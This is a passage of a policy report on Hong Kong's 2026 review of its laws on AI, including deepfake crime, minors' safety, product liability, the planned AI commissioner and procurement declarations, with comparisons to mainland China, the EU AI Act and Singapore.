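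Later that month, Lam said he would decide case by case whether to legislate. The government may need legislation where a use of AI harms the public, as deepfake fraud does, but professional guidelines or codes can be enough elsewhere. He gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to prepare documents and has to take responsibility for them, including any cases the AI invents. Guidance can work there because the courts and professional bodies can already punish lawyers. It is less convincing for an occupation with no such body.

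In a written reply to lawmakers on 15 July, the technology secretary, Sun Dong, said that bureaux and departments were looking for gaps in the law and that the legal review group would then examine what they found. He did not promise a right to one's likeness. He also pointed to a separate study of deepfake crime. According to the government's text of the reply, the eventual aim is "more comprehensive legislation" on threats to public order from information technology. This is a firmer commitment than the government had made a year earlier, but it applies only to crime.

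By 5 November, bureaux and departments had finished an initial review of more than 600 ordinances, according to 星島日報's *法律周2026探討AI挑戰 林定國強調法律界須堅守以人為本與誠信原則* (2026). This figure is the number of ordinances reviewed, not the number that need changing. The government chose three subjects for deeper study: crime that uses AI, the safety of minors on social media, and liability for damage caused by AI products.

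On 2 December Lam told a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that the government was considering new or amended laws on AI (界面, *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规，已初步检视超600条现行法例*, 2026). He did not announce a general AI act, and as of 5 December there was no bill on any of the three subjects.

### Which body does what

Several bodies with similar names now share this work, and Lam has a role in most of it.

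- **The legal review group**, led by the Department of Justice, coordinates the search for gaps in existing ordinances. It can recommend a change to the law but cannot make one.
- **Two task forces under that group** are to study minors and liability for AI products. The government announced the first in September and the second in October. In Lam's speech on 2 December, the department was still going to set them up.
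- **The Law Reform Commission's cybercrime sub-committee** is studying crimes that people commit with the help of computers, including deepfake pornography and fraud. The commission is an advisory body outside the government departments, although the Secretary for Justice chairs it. It will consult the public before the government drafts anything.
- **The risk coordination group**, chaired by the Chief Secretary, Chan Kwok-ki, oversees the government's work on AI risks as a whole. It held its first meeting in November, and 陳 reported that it will direct bureaux to review AI risks and carry out the Policy Address.

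The sub-committee will probably determine how soon Hong Kong closes the legal gap exposed by the university case. It started work in 2019 and published its first consultation paper, on crimes such as hacking, in 2022. At that pace, a deepfake offence would be years away. Lam seems aware of the problem. According to a 星島日報 headline of 24 September, he promised that the commission would break with its usual practice and present results early.

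### The seven lines of action

Lee's Policy Address of 16 September 2026 set out seven lines of action on AI risk, with the stated aim of keeping the technology beneficial, safe and controllable. *政府數字辦將設立 AI 專員 應對 AI 新挑戰 打擊深偽投資騙局* (Vin, 2026) described most of the measures behind them. None of the measures had become law by early December.

| Line of action | What the government plans | Status, 5 December 2026 |
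|---|---|---|
| Fight crime that uses AI | Offences covering deepfakes; a power to have suspected financial scams removed from the internet | Offences under study; consultation on removals promised by the end of 2026 |
| Protect minors | A review of the risks of social media and AI chat; lessons in schools on using AI carefully | Law under study; schools to receive support under a 2026 curriculum framework |
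| Address ethical risks | An ethics and governance framework, which the DPO will develop with industry bodies | Planned; voluntary unless the government decides otherwise |
| Promote safe use across sectors | Orderly adoption in fields such as finance, medicine, law and transport | Policy aim; no new legal duty |
| Clarify liability for accidents | A review of whether existing law is adequate, followed if necessary by legislation or other rules | Under study |
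| Manage AI agents | Safety guidelines from the DPO and the new AI research institute | Planned for 2027 |
| Study the effect on jobs | An analysis in the government's labour forecasts, and training to match | Under study |

The power to remove scams is probably the closest to becoming law, because the financial services bureau has a deadline for its consultation. Scammers have used deepfakes of Lee and Elon Musk to advertise fake investments. The people behind such videos may be abroad, and removing the videos quickly could save more money than prosecuting. Since 2021 the Privacy Commissioner has been able to order platforms to take down doxxing messages, which provides a local precedent. A similar power over scams would need a careful definition of "potential" fraud, since platforms facing penalties may delete lawful advertisements to be safe.

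Liability is legally the hardest of the seven. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, the shop that bought the robot can rely on its contract with the seller, but the pedestrian has no contract to rely on and would normally have to prove negligence. The shop, the robot's maker and the developer of the model that steers it could all blame each other, and the evidence would be on their computers. Hong Kong has no general statute that makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, although the Law Reform Commission recommended one in 1998. AI makes the lack of such a statute more serious, but a law confined to AI would not help people injured by other products.

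For minors, Lam has kept both legislation and guidance open as options. During a Legislative Council debate on 8 October, lawmakers suggested guidance for different age groups while the legal review continued. Lam replied that legislation was one option but education was just as important, and that handbooks for children, parents and teachers would be more flexible, 香港商報 reported. A handbook can be issued sooner than a statute, but it cannot compel a company to change how its chatbot talks to minors.

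The Policy Address also promoted AI heavily. The government plans more than 200 AI training courses and activities by early 2028, and Sun told the same debate that it would put another HK$1 billion into its AI subsidy scheme. TVB's *施政報告2026｜加大推動各行各業應用AI 研立法規管深偽技術相關詐騙罪案* (2026) reported the government's view that it had pursued development and governance together for years. That description is fair but incomplete, because in 2026 the government stopped treating existing law as sufficient and began to look for places where it fails.

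### What changes for the Digital Policy Office

The DPO will house a new AI commissioner (AI專員), a separate post from the Commissioner for Digital Policy, who heads the office. The AI commissioner will help policy bureaux carry out the seven lines of action. The government has not announced any power for the commissioner to license, inspect or fine companies, so despite the title, the post does not appear to be a regulator like the Privacy Commissioner. Open recruitment will begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to 陳. The current government's term ends on 30 June 2027, so the commissioner will probably do most of the work under the next government.

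The commissioner could have influence within the government even without legal powers. The DPO belongs to the technology bureau and has little authority over other bureaux, such as those for education and labour. The Chief Secretary outranks the heads of both. If the commissioner can report delays to the risk coordination group, bureaux will have a reason to cooperate; otherwise, the commissioner may be limited largely to sending them reminders.

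The change that most directly affects companies is in government purchasing. Lee said at a press conference reported by 香港政府新聞網 that whenever the government buys an AI product, the DPO will require a strict declaration that the product meets the government's requirements. Vin adds that purchases must follow the DPO's guidelines and that the declarations will cover safety and ethics. The government has not announced a starting date.

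No statute is necessary, because a buyer can choose its terms. Imagine that a department wants software to sort applications for welfare payments. It could make the following part of the contract:

1. The supplier declares that it has tested the software for bias and gives the department the results.
2. The supplier arranges a yearly audit, which the Guideline only recommends.
3. The supplier reports any security failure within a fixed time.
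4. If a declaration turns out to be false, the department may withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages.

A company that dislikes these terms can decline to bid, but once it signs, a court can enforce them, so advice that is voluntary for everyone else becomes a duty for the government's suppliers. A supplier that knowingly lied to win the contract might also have committed fraud.

A declaration would be fairly easy to enforce if it named a test and a pass mark, but almost impossible if it said only that a product is "ethical". Many suppliers also build on models from foreign developers and cannot know exactly how those developers trained them. They could ask the developer for a matching promise, but a small Hong Kong firm has little bargaining power over a large AI company. Fewer firms will bid if the terms are too strict.

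The contract also protects the buyer more than the public. A person whose welfare application the software wrongly rejected could challenge the department's decision, but usually could not sue the supplier under a contract she did not sign. The terms also would not apply when the supplier sold the same software to a private employer. Lee said the government would share its experience in a more standardised form if the declarations worked well. Banks and other large buyers could then copy the terms into their own contracts. This would extend the terms without a law, but only to firms whose customers insist on them.

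## Hong Kong compared with mainland China, the EU and Singapore

Mainland China and the European Union impose binding duties specific to AI. Singapore, like Hong Kong, relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, but it has also passed narrow laws against particular online harms. The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| | Hong Kong | Mainland China | EU | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is binding | General ordinances such as the PDPO | Ministerial rules on generative AI, labels and AI companions | The AI Act, in stages until August 2028 | Data protection law; statutes on particular online harms |
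| Who enforces it | Privacy Commissioner, police, sector regulators | The internet regulator and other ministries | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities | Data, media and online safety authorities; police |
| Before launch | No general duty; permits for a few products | Security assessment and algorithm filing for some public services | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No general duty |
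| Labels | No general duty | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file | Notices for chatbots and deepfakes; machine-readable marks | No general duty |
| Penalties | HK$50,000 and two years in prison for defying a privacy enforcement notice | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Up to S$1 million or 10% of local turnover under the data law |

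### Mainland China: rules for each kind of service

The mainland regulates AI through separate rules for different services rather than a single AI law. The main rules for chatbots and image generators are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them with six other bodies. The Interim Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in the mainland. They don't cover a factory that uses a model only for its own staff, or a university that studies one without offering it to the public.

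Providers must use training data and models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Much of this resembles the Hong Kong Guideline's advice to developers, but the duties on content go much further. Generated material must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not incite subversion, undermine national unity or harm the nation's image. The provider is responsible as the producer of the content, even though a user typed the request. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

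Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The phrase has no numerical threshold, and in practice it covers most chatbots for the general public. A 2024 technical document from a national standards committee illustrates the work involved. The provider samples its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

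The Interim Measures rely on other statutes for fines. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual turnover. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension is probably a greater threat than a fine to a company whose only product is a chatbot.

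Since 1 September 2025, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) has required hidden labels in the data of generated files, and visible or audible ones where the content could mislead people. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code. A mandatory national standard sets the formats, such as the letters "AI" in text or a particular rhythm in audio, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and warn viewers. If a file has no label but shows traces of AI, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content.

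As an exception, the provider may supply a file without a visible label if a user requests it. The provider must first explain the user's own duty to label the file, and must keep a record for at least six months. The record could help investigators, but not people who have already been deceived by a fake.

In 2026 the CAC and four other bodies added rules for human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they apply to products that offer ongoing emotional interaction, but not to customer service or work assistants. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must assess a product's safety before launch and step in when a user appears suicidal. The maximum fine is only RMB 200,000, but regulators can also shut a service down. Zhao, in *China's new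 AI rules*, groups these rules with two other developments that July, on AI ethics and AI agents, and sees a shift from broad principles to detailed rules.

Mainland China may yet adopt a comprehensive AI law. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation (MLex, *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*, 2026). By May the cabinet's agenda included faster work on such a law (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). The economic planning agency repeated the aim in November, but the mainland still had no unified AI law when 覃 (2026) covered the announcement in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*.

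### Why the mainland rules do not apply in Hong Kong

The Basic Law, which serves as Hong Kong's constitution, keeps the city's legal system separate from the mainland's. Under Article 18, a national law applies in Hong Kong only if it appears in Annex III, which may list only laws on defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside the city's autonomy. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can add a law to the annex after consulting its Basic Law Committee and the Hong Kong government. Hong Kong then applies the law by promulgating it or by passing its own legislation.

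Annex III of the Basic Law, which lists the national laws that apply in Hong Kong, includes no AI law. The mainland's Interim Measures on generative AI cannot be added because ministries wrote them, and Annex III is for laws passed by the national legislature. A comprehensive AI law from the legislature could be added, but only if Beijing treated its subject as outside Hong Kong's autonomy. That would be difficult for ordinary consumer protection and easier for national security. The Standing Committee added the National Security Law in 2020, which shows that the list can change quickly when Beijing considers a subject a national matter.

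The Interim Measures apply to a Hong Kong company when it serves the mainland public. The CAC can have other authorities block a service from outside the mainland that breaks the rules. A company with no mainland office might never pay a fine, but it could quickly lose all its mainland customers. If it opened a subsidiary in Shenzhen to offer its chatbot there, the subsidiary would have to follow the full set of rules.

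Some cases are less clear, such as a mainland resident with a Hong Kong bank account who opens the bank's app at home in Shenzhen. The Interim Measures do not specify whether they cover any service that can be reached from the mainland or only services aimed at it. A cautious bank would switch off the chatbot for users on the mainland until it had mainland legal advice.

### The EU: one law, applied in stages

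The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes different duties on different uses of AI. It prohibits some practices, such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, a paper from the financial trade association AFME, summarises the rules for these systems. Providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and the system must undergo a conformity assessment before launch. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties. The act imposes hardly any duties on most other AI, such as spam filters.

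Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against hackers.

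The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
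|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules; enforcement of the duties already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks from generators that were on the market before August |
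| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Most high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply to them need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended articles. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

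The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the products that their developers build on them, while national authorities handle most other systems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaching the main duties for high-risk systems or disclosure. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Developers of general-purpose models can also be fined up to €15 million or 3%, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

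The act applies to companies in Hong Kong that put AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Once the high-risk rules take effect, a Hong Kong recruitment firm that uses AI to rank applicants for a client in Paris would have to comply. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk.

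The ban that started on 2 December, which is relevant to the University of Hong Kong case, prohibits companies from marketing AI that is meant to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or that foreseeably does so because it lacks reasonable safeguards. But the act's definition of a "deployer" (the user of a system) excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A student who privately made such images would therefore appear to fall under national criminal law, while the company behind the tool could face the act's highest fines.

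### Similar tiers with different legal effects

The Hong Kong Guideline's four risk tiers resemble the EU's, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. Hiring software, for example, is high-risk under the AI Act and limited risk under the Guideline. From December 2027, the supplier of such software in the EU must assess it and register it in an EU database before launch. A rejected applicant in the EU who suffers a significant effect can ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the decision, but an applicant in Hong Kong has no equivalent right.

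The EU's "conformity assessment" is less strict than it may sound, because suppliers of hiring software assess their own systems. But they risk a fine if they do this badly. A supplier who concludes that its product is an exception to the high-risk category must still register it, which gives regulators somewhere to start looking.

For less dangerous systems, the Guideline recommends more than the EU requires, since the AI Act mandates neither self-certification nor annual audits. The Digital Policy Office notes in the Guideline's appendix that the act leaves low-risk systems unregulated. Because the Guideline is voluntary, the office can recommend an audit of every educational tool without having to justify the cost, as a legislature would if it made audits mandatory.

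### Singapore: voluntary frameworks and narrow laws

Singapore's approach is the closest of the three to Hong Kong's. Its media and data protection regulators published a voluntary framework for AI in 2019 and revised it in 2020. A framework for generative AI followed in 2024, covering nine subjects, including data, incident reporting, testing and the origin of content.

In January 2026, seven months before Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner published her guidance, the media regulator added a framework for AI agents. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and powers before using it, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and give users enough information to act responsibly. It also recommends checkpoints where a person must approve an important or irreversible action. For example, an agent could search for flights unattended but would need a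 person's approval before paying.

Singapore also offers tools for checking whether an AI system works as intended. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines software tests with a checklist based on 11 principles. Project Moonshot, from 2024, tests applications built on large language models with standard questions and simulated attacks. Both are free, and neither certifies that a product is safe, but they give companies a starting point for testing, which the Hong Kong Guideline does not.

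The binding rules concern particular harms:

- **Election deepfakes.** A 2024 law prohibits publishing realistic fakes of candidates' words or actions during an election period. A social media company that disobeys an order to remove one can face a fine of S$1 million.
- **Scams.** Under the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023, the authorities can order platforms to block suspected scam content. In September 2025 the police used the act to order Meta to act against scammers impersonating officials on Facebook.
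- **Online abuse.** The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act of 2025 provides for a commission that can order the removal of content such as intimate images, including AI-made ones. Victims can also sue.
- **Intimate images.** The Penal Code covers altered images, and under some conditions it is an offence merely to possess one without the consent of the person shown. Prosecutors in a case like the one at the University of Hong Kong would have had an offence to consider.

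Hong Kong's 2026 plans on deepfakes and scams largely follow this pattern of narrow laws. Singapore already has the mandatory breach reporting and administrative fines that the PDPO amendments would introduce. The main difference is that Singapore has passed its laws, while Hong Kong has only announced most of its own.

Liability for AI products is an exception to the pattern. Singapore has no special statute on it, and the closest model for Hong Kong is the EU's revised rules on defective products, which will expressly cover software from 9 December 2026. Hong Kong has no law specifically against election deepfakes, although its offence of publishing false statements about a candidate would cover many of them.

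### The bank chatbot in each jurisdiction

A bank that took its chatbot from Hong Kong to the other three places would have different work to do in each:

- **Mainland China.** The bank would need a model that satisfies the Interim Measures, and would have to label the conversation as AI. It would also be responsible for the chatbot's political statements, so it would probably block every subject except banking. The bank would have to check whether its service needs a security assessment, but the rules on human-like AI would not apply.
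- **The EU.** Since August 2026, customers must know that they are talking to AI. If the bank offers the chatbot under its own name, it counts as the provider and must also see that the generated text has machine-readable marks. Assessing a person's creditworthiness will be a high-risk use from December 2027.
- **Singapore.** The work would be closest to that in Hong Kong. The bank would have to follow data protection law and satisfy its supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. It could use Project Moonshot to test the chatbot before launch.

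Hong Kong is stricter than the EU on at least one point. The HKMA expects banks to offer customers an opt-out or a review when they use chatbots, whereas the AI Act does not give customers a general right to refuse a chatbot.

### Should Hong Kong align with the mainland?

One commercial argument for aligning Hong Kong's rules with the mainland's is that companies operating in both places would save money if they could use one set of tests and labels. A Hong Kong start-up that wants customers in Shenzhen must meet the mainland's rules anyway. Hong Kong also depends partly on mainland technology. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from Hong Kong in July 2024, and HKGAI built its model on one from the mainland company DeepSeek.

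Hong Kong has already converged somewhat with the mainland without legislation. For example, the Privacy Commissioner's advice on AI agents drew partly on mainland guidelines. Aligning with the mainland might also burden companies less than its rules suggest. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that Chinese AI regulation is lenient in practice because the state also wants the industry to grow. However, such leniency would depend on officials' priorities and could end without a change in the law, so it is a poor basis for a company's long-term plans.

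The strongest reason for Hong Kong to keep its approach distinct from the mainland's is the mainland's control of content. A duty to uphold socialist values would be hard to reconcile with the freedom of speech promised in the Basic Law, even though Hong Kong's national security laws already restrict some speech. It could also drive away foreign companies that use the city because its courts and rules differ from the mainland's. They would have little reason to accept mainland restrictions without gaining access to the mainland market.

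Hong Kong can cooperate with the mainland on technical matters without copying its content rules. Since December 2023, companies have been able to use a standard contract to send personal data between Hong Kong and nearby mainland cities. Companies that use it face simpler mainland requirements, and neither side had to adopt the other's privacy law. Labels for AI content could work similarly. The mainland and the EU now both require hidden marks in generated files, so a Hong Kong standard compatible with both would help exporters to either market.
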